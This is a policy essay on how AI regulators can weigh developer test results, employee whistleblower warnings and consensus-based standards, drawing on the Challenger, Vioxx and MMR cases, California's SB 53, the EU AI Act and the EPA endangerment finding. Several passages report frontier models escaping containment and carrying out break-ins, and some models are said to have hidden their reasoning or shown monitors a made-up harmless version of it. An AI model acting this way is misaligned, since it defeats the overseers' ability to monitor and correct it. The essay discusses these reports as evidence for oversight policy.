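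Independent funding can make a field less reliable if the funder rewards past output. In one version of their model, Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funded every researcher who ran more than 75 trials per round. A researcher with 70 trials would not qualify, but would with another 20 paid for by a company. The agency therefore gave extra money to researchers the company had already chosen, and the field became less reliable. When the agency ignored company-funded trials, its grants made the field considerably more reliable. A public funder of AI safety research could do the same by discounting papers that depended on a developer's money or computing power, and by reserving some grants for methods that developers don't support.

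Guaranteed access deals most directly with selective sharing. The regulator could require developers to register each safety test before running it and to hand over every result, so it could see if any were missing. Outside researchers would also need data on how people use released models, and the right to publish without a developer's permission. Companies have legitimate worries about customers' privacy and details that could help attackers, but a regulator can restrict who sees such material without letting the developer choose which results count. In the running example, the regulator would then receive all 40 tests. It would still need someone who could judge whether the ten failures mattered without relying on the developer for the answer.

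## What happens to minority warnings

Even if the developer hands over all 40 test results, the regulator won't learn about a test that nobody ran. Only the two employees know which tools the testers lacked. Their letter is a minority warning, a claim of danger by experts or employees whose view most of their field or organisation does not share. The letter helps the regulator only if the employees send it and nobody blocks or weakens it first.

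### From the employee to the official

Contracts can prevent employees from voicing warnings. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. Whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and the risks they feared weren't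 illegal.

Employees who are free to speak may still fear for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even when a company has good grounds for a dismissal, it can frighten colleagues who don't know what those grounds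 were.

Managers may also hear a warning and not act on it. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in Business Standard. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 杨's (2026) report for the Chinese site DoNews, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

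If the two employees in the running example get past their managers, a reviewer may ask them to prove that the model is dangerous. They can't, because the proof would require tools the testers never had. And if the regulator's panel takes up their objection, its chair may still write in the summary only that the tests were adequate.

Suppose each of these five obstacles lets through 70 per cent of warnings. Then only about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) reach the regulator, so silence from inside a company is weak evidence of safety. Suppose also that employees always object to a dangerous model and object to a safe one a third of the time. Hearing nothing would rule out danger if every warning got through, but when only 17 per cent do, it should lower the regulator's odds of danger by only about 12 per cent.

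### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the forecast was for freezing weather. They thought cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. The coldest earlier launch, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak, so the engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could destroy a shuttle and its crew.

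NASA's booster managers objected that the data were inconclusive. The objection had some merit, because the engineers' charts included a launch at 75°F (24°C) that had also damaged a ring. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers. Boisjoly later testified that NASA normally asked contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

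The officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard about the argument. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their charts compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings. The commission compared all the flights and found damage on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is C(7,4)/C(24,4), or about 1 in 300. Nobody did this calculation that night, and it makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was because the commission chose the 63°F cutoff afterwards.

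Even the weaker evidence justified waiting, because a delay of a day or two would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew. The managers should have asked how strong a case they needed for such a short delay, instead of asking whether the engineers had proved theirs.

### Graham and Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. A year later, a trial by its maker, Merck, found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested, reasonably, that naproxen protected the heart. In 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled for describing the trial on the drug's label. When Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the Vioxx trials in 2004, they found that there had been strong evidence of harm by the end of 2000, and that any protective effect of naproxen was too small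 to explain it.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, studied the medical records of 1.4 million people in California. By August 2004 he had found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease, and he wanted to recommend that doctors not prescribe them. He told a Senate committee that November that his managers had pressed him to soften this conclusion. By his account, one office suggested he change it because the FDA was not considering a warning against high doses. If so, the agency was fitting its reading of the evidence to a decision it had already made. FDA officials said they had only questioned his methods, as reviewers should.

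Merck had meanwhile withdrawn Vioxx in September, after another of its own trials found that patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. Graham and his co-authors estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. FDA managers disputed this extrapolation, but few people still doubt that the drug was dangerous.

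In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee agreed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart problems, yet voted 17 to 15 that patients should be able to get it. Graham had been right about the risk, but that did not settle whether to ban a drug that might still be worth taking for people whom nothing else helped.

### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders in the medical journal The Lancet. The parents of eight of them linked the first symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The study had no comparison group, and the paper stated that it had not proved a link. But at a press conference, Wakefield called for single vaccines in place of MMR.

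This warning got past every obstacle that had stopped Boisjoly and Graham. A leading journal published it, newspapers repeated it for years, and many parents acted on it. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013, mostly among children who had missed the vaccine during the scare, infected about 1,200 people and killed a 25-year-old man.

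By 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children had found that autism was no more common among vaccinated children than unvaccinated ones. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that Wakefield had taken a total of more than £400,000 from lawyers who were preparing to sue vaccine makers, and that he had misreported the histories of the children in his paper. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, and Wakefield lost his licence to practise.

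Nobody outside knew about the money in 1998, but anyone could see that 12 selected patients were very weak evidence. They were enough to justify a larger study, but not giving up a vaccine when doing so would certainly bring back measles. Most of the harm came from people who acted on the claim when they only had reason to investigate it.

### Selection in hindsight

Boisjoly and Graham are famous because disasters proved them right. Hardly anyone writes about an engineer who opposed a launch that then went well. Warnings that managers heeded are nearly as hard to find, since a delayed launch that would have failed looks like one that would have succeeded. Anyone who learns about dissent from the famous cases will therefore think ignored warnings are usually true, though someone who had studied only vaccine scares might think they are nearly always false.

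A fair estimate of how often minority warnings prove right needs a list of warnings recorded before the outcomes were known. Graham gave a short one at the same Senate hearing, when he named five other drugs whose safety the FDA should look at again. Two of the five later left the market at the FDA's request, Bextra in 2005 and Meridia in 2010. Crestor became one of the best-selling drugs in the world. Serevent stayed on sale with a strong warning, and the drug in Accutane stayed available under strict controls. Graham was a specialist with access to the agency's data, so we should not expect every dissenter to do as well. A regulator could build a much better list by logging every warning it receives about AI models and recording years later which ones were right.

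### What a screened warning is worth

Suppose that 5 per cent of minority warnings are true. The regulator screens them by asking whether the person has first-hand knowledge, whether the claim is specific enough to check, and whether the developer has already answered it. This screen passes 80 per cent of the true warnings and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, the result would be:

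| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 warnings that pass, 40 are true, or about 30 per cent. Passing a fairly good screen therefore makes a warning six times as likely to be true, but it is still more likely to be false. The screen also rejects ten true warnings, which is a reason to keep rejected warnings on file in case a later one matches.

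The result depends heavily on what share of all warnings are true, which nobody knows for AI. If 1 per cent were true, only 7 per cent of the warnings passed would be true. If 20 per cent were true, 67 per cent of those passed would be true.

At 30 per cent, the regulator's decision depends on how the net harm of banning a harmless model, *C*, compares with the net benefit of banning a dangerous one, *L*. If *p* is the chance that the warning is true, a ban is worth it on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* at 30 per cent, *L* has to be more than about 2.3 times *C*.

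If *C* is 100, *L* is 150 and an inquiry costs 5, an immediate ban loses 26 on average. An inquiry followed by a ban only if the warning proves true gains 39, provided the inquiry gets the answer right and finishes before any harm occurs. In this ordinary case, the warning justifies an inquiry but not a ban. The inquiry can be imperfect, too. If it confirmed 90 per cent of true warnings and 5 per cent of false ones, and made different mistakes from the screen, a warning that survived both would be 88 per cent likely to be true.

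If *L* were 1,000, as it might be for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, an immediate ban would be worth it even at 30 per cent. The inquiry would still be better if it could finish before any harm occurred, but often it can't. The sensible course is then to hold the model back while the inquiry runs, as NASA could have delayed Challenger's launch. Withdrawing the MMR vaccine, by contrast, would itself have been dangerous.

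### Procedures that carry dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power stations, has a formal route for employees who think the agency is making a safety mistake. Its differing professional opinions programme works like this:

1. The employee first tries to settle the matter with a supervisor, and then submits the disagreement in writing.
2. A panel, usually of three people who did not work on the original decision, examines it. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats.
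3. A senior manager reads the panel's report and gives a written decision with reasons.
4. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency, and can ask it to publish the case.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme to argue that the plant should shut down. Geologists had found another earthquake fault nearby, and he thought the operator had not shown that the plant met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed with him, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. But he got a reasoned answer and outsiders could read both sides, which is all the programme guarantees.

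It is harder to say whether the programme makes plants safer. The NRC's evaluations have relied heavily on surveys and interviews, which can measure whether employees trust a procedure but not how often the rejected opinions were right. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of the NRC, used the agency's own staff surveys to argue that many employees feared that raising safety concerns would harm their careers. The programme gets a dissent past the managers and the summary, but it can't do much to reduce that fear.

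Advisory committees can publish their dissents. Members of the FDA's committees used to vote one after another, and the economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord found signs in the voting records that some members followed earlier votes. Since 2007, members have voted at the same time and then explained their votes in public, so the FDA can see the minority's reasons as well as its size.

The physicist Richard Feynman dissented as a member of the Rogers Commission, threatening to take his name off its report unless it included his separate account of the shuttle's reliability. The commission printed his account as an appendix, which became more famous than the report. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers had told Feynman it was closer to 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about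 1 in 68. Feynman's dissent is only one success, though, and nobody seems to have measured how often published dissents change a regulator's decision.

Researchers know more about assigned critics, people whose job is to argue against the group's view. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions with an assigned critic than with an expert's recommendation alone. But in experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters led others to think more widely and find more original solutions, while the assigned critics sometimes only led others to think of more arguments for their existing views. These were short exercises, mostly with students, so they are only a rough guide to how a panel of specialists would behave. They suggest that the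 regulator in the running example should include the two employees in the discussion and appoint a critic only when no real dissenter is available.

### What whistleblower law protects

All these procedures assume that somebody has spoken up, and the law can make doing so less dangerous. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection in the California law. Any employee is protected when reporting that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to this group, and a researcher who trains models and sees something alarming might not.

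The danger must also be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists. Still, the two employees in the running example would have trouble meeting this standard, because they don't claim that the model is dangerous. They would have a stronger case if they could say that the developer had not done the testing it promised in its published safety framework, since that would violate SB 53.

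Protection also depends on whom employees tell. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. According to a California Assembly analysis, the Legislature also removed contractors from the protections before passing the law, although contractors do some of the adversarial testing of models before release.

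SB 53 does more about managers who ignore or withhold a warning. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the whistleblower every month what they have done about the report. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except anyone accused in them, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring reached top executives without such a rule, so it would have helped them only if the directors had cared more than the executives did.

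In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. This rule matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where neither side can easily prove its account. The directive protects reports of breaches of law, and the AI Act requires proper testing of the riskiest general-purpose models, so a complaint about poor testing is a complaint about a possible breach. The directive sounds narrower than SB 53 because it doesn't protect reports of lawful dangers, but the employees in the running example may have better protection in Europe than in California. Their report could also reach the Act's scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal warning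 called a qualified alert.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, partly because federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades. They also like its ban on contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. Congress had passed neither the bill nor the amendment by that autumn.

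Other bills could take away California employees' whistleblower protections unless Congress replaced them at the same time. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would both override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

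In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies were also disclosing a series of break-ins by their models at the time, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Coxon.

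Campaigners quickly used such warnings. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards. Oddly, the letter listed whistleblower protection only among other useful measures, not among its minimum demands.

The broadest warning came in late November, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a harmless version of it for human monitors.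 Some of these people thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Neither company denied this in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training one model to improve security. The remark about internal models supports part of the warning. A regulator that examines models only when they go on sale will never see the ones that worry these employees most.

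Two dozen anonymous people can't show a regulator what share of the staff agrees with them, and they may have spoken to Axios because they were more worried than their colleagues. But over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking for a slower pace. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described many former colleagues as terrified by the systems they were building, and said such views were not fringe inside the companies. These warnings may no longer come from a minority, and they are more believable because they run against the employees' financial interests.

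Still, the people who spoke to Axios made several claims at once. A regulator with the power to demand records could find out within weeks whether a particular model escaped its restrictions in a particular test. But whether companies should stop training new models depends on how much risk is acceptable. The report gives a regulator ample reason to ask for the containment records of every unreleased frontier model, but it doesn't justify a ban by itself.

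Some people think the worried employees should leave. In an October 2026 open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) told AI researchers who truly put safety first that it was time to quit the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has a stake in their decision, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, and said it needed people like them.

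The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses its strongest critics. If six members of a safety team of 20 think the testing is inadequate, a regulator who interviews three members at random has a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one critic. If four of the six resign and the company replaces them with people who are content with the testing, the chance falls to 28 per cent. The regulator would hear more agreement even though the model had not changed.

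People who stay may not speak up, though. Coxon said that many of his former colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying only to make their own work as safe as possible. A critic who says nothing is no use to a regulator unless the regulator asks the right question. People who leave can talk more freely, within the limits of their contracts, and some move to places where they can still examine models, as Benton did by joining METR.

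However, former safety staff's inside knowledge goes out of date quickly, because a company can retrain a model within weeks. A regulator could interview them as soon as they resign, while they still know which tests the current model has had and which ones someone requested but didn't get.

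## Rules that rely on the field's consensus

Under a consensus-based design, the field decides which tests developers must run, and the law makes that decision binding. Legislators have regulated toys, lifts and medical devices this way for decades, and the AI laws of the European Union and several American states now use parts of this approach. A former employee who tells a regulator that a developer skipped a test has grounds for complaint only if someone has decided which tests are required.

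### How a standard becomes an obligation

American toy safety shows the steps:

1. A committee at ASTM International, a private standards organisation, agrees on a toy standard. Manufacturers, testing laboratories and consumer groups take part.
2. Congress makes the standard compulsory, as it did in 2008.
3. Manufacturers have laboratories test their toys against the standard, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces it.
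4. When the committee revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the Commission objects that it doesn't improve safety.

The Commission can still recall a toy that meets the standard if it turns out to be dangerous. But its staff don't have to work out for themselves how strong a magnet must be to injure a child who swallows it.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires American federal agencies that need a technical standard to use one from a "voluntary consensus" body, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and to explain any exception to the White House budget office. Under that office's guidance, these bodies should be open, balance the interests involved and hear appeals, while the agency still decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, a committee can decide how to measure lead in paint, but the agency is responsible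 for the legal limit. In practice, many standards combine technical methods with decisions about risk, because a committee that sets the length of a test also decides how much risk of missing a fault to accept.

In these committees, consensus means general agreement in which no important group keeps up a serious objection. Members must consider every objection, but they needn't satisfy everyone. A standard therefore records what the interested parties were willing to accept. That may reflect accumulated evidence, as expert consensus does, or a bargain, and the published text rarely shows which.

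The EU gives standards their legal force differently. Its product laws set out general requirements, such as that a machine must not endanger its operator. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the details, and national standards bodies vote on the draft. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a "harmonised standard". A product that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the product as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise.

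Manufacturers may ignore a harmonised standard, but then they have to prove by other means that their product complies with the law. A developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply and, unlike a developer with a safety case, does not have to prove anything more. A regulator who still suspects a problem has to find the evidence.

Outsiders can't always read these rules easily, because standards organisations sell their texts. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release four toy safety standards to two campaign groups, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and citizens need to know what the law requires.

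### "State of the art" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act offers the presumption of conformity to both developers of general-purpose models and makers of high-risk systems, but work on standards has so far mostly concerned high-risk uses. The Commission requested those standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC were still drafting them in October 2025. They decided to let some drafts skip the final vote and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

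The delay also held up the law. In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that moved the main rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because companies would otherwise have had no standards to follow. The package also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, starting in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Legislators could act faster on the ban because they didn't have to wait for a committee to agree on a method of measurement.

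The Act requires the riskiest general-purpose models to be evaluated with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This ties the legal duty to the field's current methods, not to a particular document, so the duty can become stricter as methods improve, but someone still has to decide what the state of the art is.

German courts have long dealt with such wording. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three phrases that legislators use:

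- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** Officials only need to find out what most practitioners accept. This is easy to apply, but the law lags behind technical progress.
- **State of the art.** The law refers to the front of technical development, whether or not most practitioners have adopted it. Officials then have to enter into the experts' disputes to decide what is necessary and feasible.
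- **State of science and technology.** The law requires whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the authorities may not license the plant.

EU law doesn't have to follow these German definitions, but they show that a "state of the art" standard requires a regulator to defer more to the best experts than to typical ones, so the regulator can't apply it by counting how many experts hold each view.

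The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of the gap until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The Commission and the member states then accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods comply with the Act. Signing doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

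The Code makes much the same distinction as the German court. It treats "best practice" as what developers of such models accept among themselves, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art. They also promise to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, so a developer can't defend a weak test by saying its competitors' tests are equally weak.

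The chapter relies on a fairly small group of experts. Bengio, who helps lead both international scientific bodies on AI, also led one of the working groups that drafted the chapter. If these experts have missed a kind of danger, the Code may well omit it.

Even agreed wording can leave a lot open to interpretation. One of the Code's commitments requires developers to assign four responsibilities for managing risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still examining how developers should interpret this commitment, drawing partly on best practice in other safety-critical industries. That is sensible for management questions, since banks and airlines have similar problems, but older industries can't supply a method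 for finding out what a frontier model can do.

### California's duty to describe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, refers to the field's consensus more loosely. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't say which standards these are or require a developer to adopt any. A developer could comply with this clause by explaining in its published framework that it found none of them suitable. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

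The law's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to undergo yearly audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked for an approach based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. A working group of academics then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended the principle of "trust but verify".

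The reasoning starts from the evidence dilemma, in which a state that writes detailed rules now may fix bad ones in law, but a state that waits for good evidence may act too late. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues explain how the law tries to escape this dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the technical expertise. In return, they must disclose evidence that lets officials check the safeguards and write better rules later.

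Critics doubt that SB 53 will make companies keep their promises. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law gives the state no systematic way to check, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a foundation with limited reach and asks whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

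The Carnegie report is more favourable but concedes much of this. It recommends that California strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models, and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make abilities grow faster than anyone can write rules. Officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first. The rules therefore already rely on trust, although much of the means of verification does not yet exist.

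Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. The report discloses all three moves. Its main criticisms would mean more scrutiny for developers, so they are unlikely to stem from a bias in developers' favour.

The law will also be slow to adapt. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains.

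New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls this the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

### The endangerment finding

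None of the AI laws is old enough to show how well a regulator can defend a decision based on consensus, but American climate policy has a much longer record. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any pollutant from new vehicles that it judges to contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". For years the agency declined to apply this to greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the gases were pollutants under the Act, and that the EPA had to answer the scientific question or give a reason grounded in the statute for not doing so.

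The EPA (2009) concluded in its "endangerment finding" that six greenhouse gases were a danger. It relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council, which together covered thousands of studies, and did not redo the science. The agency said it used these assessments because they addressed the questions it had to answer, were recent and comprehensive, and had gone through stricter review than any single journal article.

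Some critics demanded a new, independent assessment. The EPA replied that any new assessment would have to give weight to the same reports, and that its own scientists had helped write and review some of them. The first point is persuasive, but the second, while it shows expertise, also means that the agency was partly relying on its own work. The EPA was also reassured that the American program's 2009 report incorporated findings from the IPCC's 2007 report. By Goldman's test, that agreement is weak confirmation, because one report drew on the other. The case for the consensus rested on the many kinds of evidence behind the reports, from basic physics to temperature records.

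The agency kept the scientific question separate from the standard of proof. Following a 1976 court decision about lead in petrol, it held that danger depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so even a small chance of catastrophe could count as a danger.

States and industry groups sued, arguing that the EPA had handed its judgement over to the IPCC and the other bodies. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this argument "little more than a semantic trick" in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A* (2012). The judges found that the agency had examined how the reports were written, what they said and how strong the agreement was, and had then used them as evidence for its own decision. They added that the EPA is "not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faces a scientific question. The ruling allows a regulator to defer to experts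 on the science as long as it can show that it examined why they deserve it.

The finding supported vehicle rules under three presidents, including Donald Trump in his first term. In his second term, his administration tried to reopen the scientific question. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists who doubted the mainstream view, and their report came out in July 2025. Within days the EPA proposed to repeal the finding, relying partly on that report to argue that the 2009 projections had been too pessimistic.

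This part of the plan failed. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, concluded that the evidence of harm had become stronger since 2009. The Energy Department disbanded its group, and in January 2026 a federal court ruled that the group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

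The EPA (2026) repealed the finding anyway in February, along with all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. A footnote states that the agency did not rely on the Energy Department's report for any part of the decision. The administrator still had "concerns" about the 2009 science, but the EPA made no new scientific finding. It gave three other grounds and said that each would be enough alone:

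- The Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and the agency may not find a danger without setting standards at the same time or separate the danger from the vehicles' own contribution to it.
- Climate policy is a "major question", which under recent Supreme Court decisions an agency may decide only if Congress has clearly authorised it.
- The standards are futile. The EPA estimated that ending all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C by 2100.

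The futility argument holds only if climate models are valid, so it relies on the consensus that the administration had tried to weaken. The EPA compared its figure with a recent 0.14°C variation in global temperature, which is a poor comparison because short-term variation averages out, unlike a lasting change. A better objection to regulating is that one country's vehicles are a small part of a global problem. The agency had answered in 2009 that every contributor must do its part. The agency and the appeals court had also both held that the effect of future standards had no bearing on whether the gases were dangerous.

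The economic case was also shaky. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) reported in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* that Trump announced savings of $1.3 trillion, but the agency's own main estimate of the costs was almost $1.5 trillion, excluding any harm to health or the climate.

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the same appeals court on the day the EPA published it. A month later 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties joined them, according to the timeline kept by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. Many of the challengers also object that the EPA changed its futility analysis after public comment had closed. On 29 July most of them asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the agency could redo the analysis, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). Menton supports the repeal and regards the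 request as a delaying tactic. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the case was still pending on 19 November.

The consensus made it hard for a hostile administration to deny the facts, but it couldn't protect the legal power to act on them. Harvard EELP expects that if the courts accept the EPA's reading of the Act, future administrations will be unable to use it to regulate greenhouse gases, however strong the science becomes. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to act on expert consensus would need to clearly give it the power to do so.

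An AI regulator would also find it harder to copy what the EPA did in 2009. Scientists had studied for decades whether greenhouse gases are dangerous, but whether a frontier model is dangerous is a new question at every release. The field can agree in advance on how to test for an ability, but no assessment report will contain the result for a model released last week.

### What the design gains and loses

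The main benefit of these rules is that they give the regulator expertise it could never afford to hire. The AI Office's 36 evaluators can check many developers' documents against an agreed list of tests in the time it would take them to repeat the tests on one model. Developers benefit too, because they know before they start what will satisfy the law, and a new minister or commissioner can't easily change those requirements.

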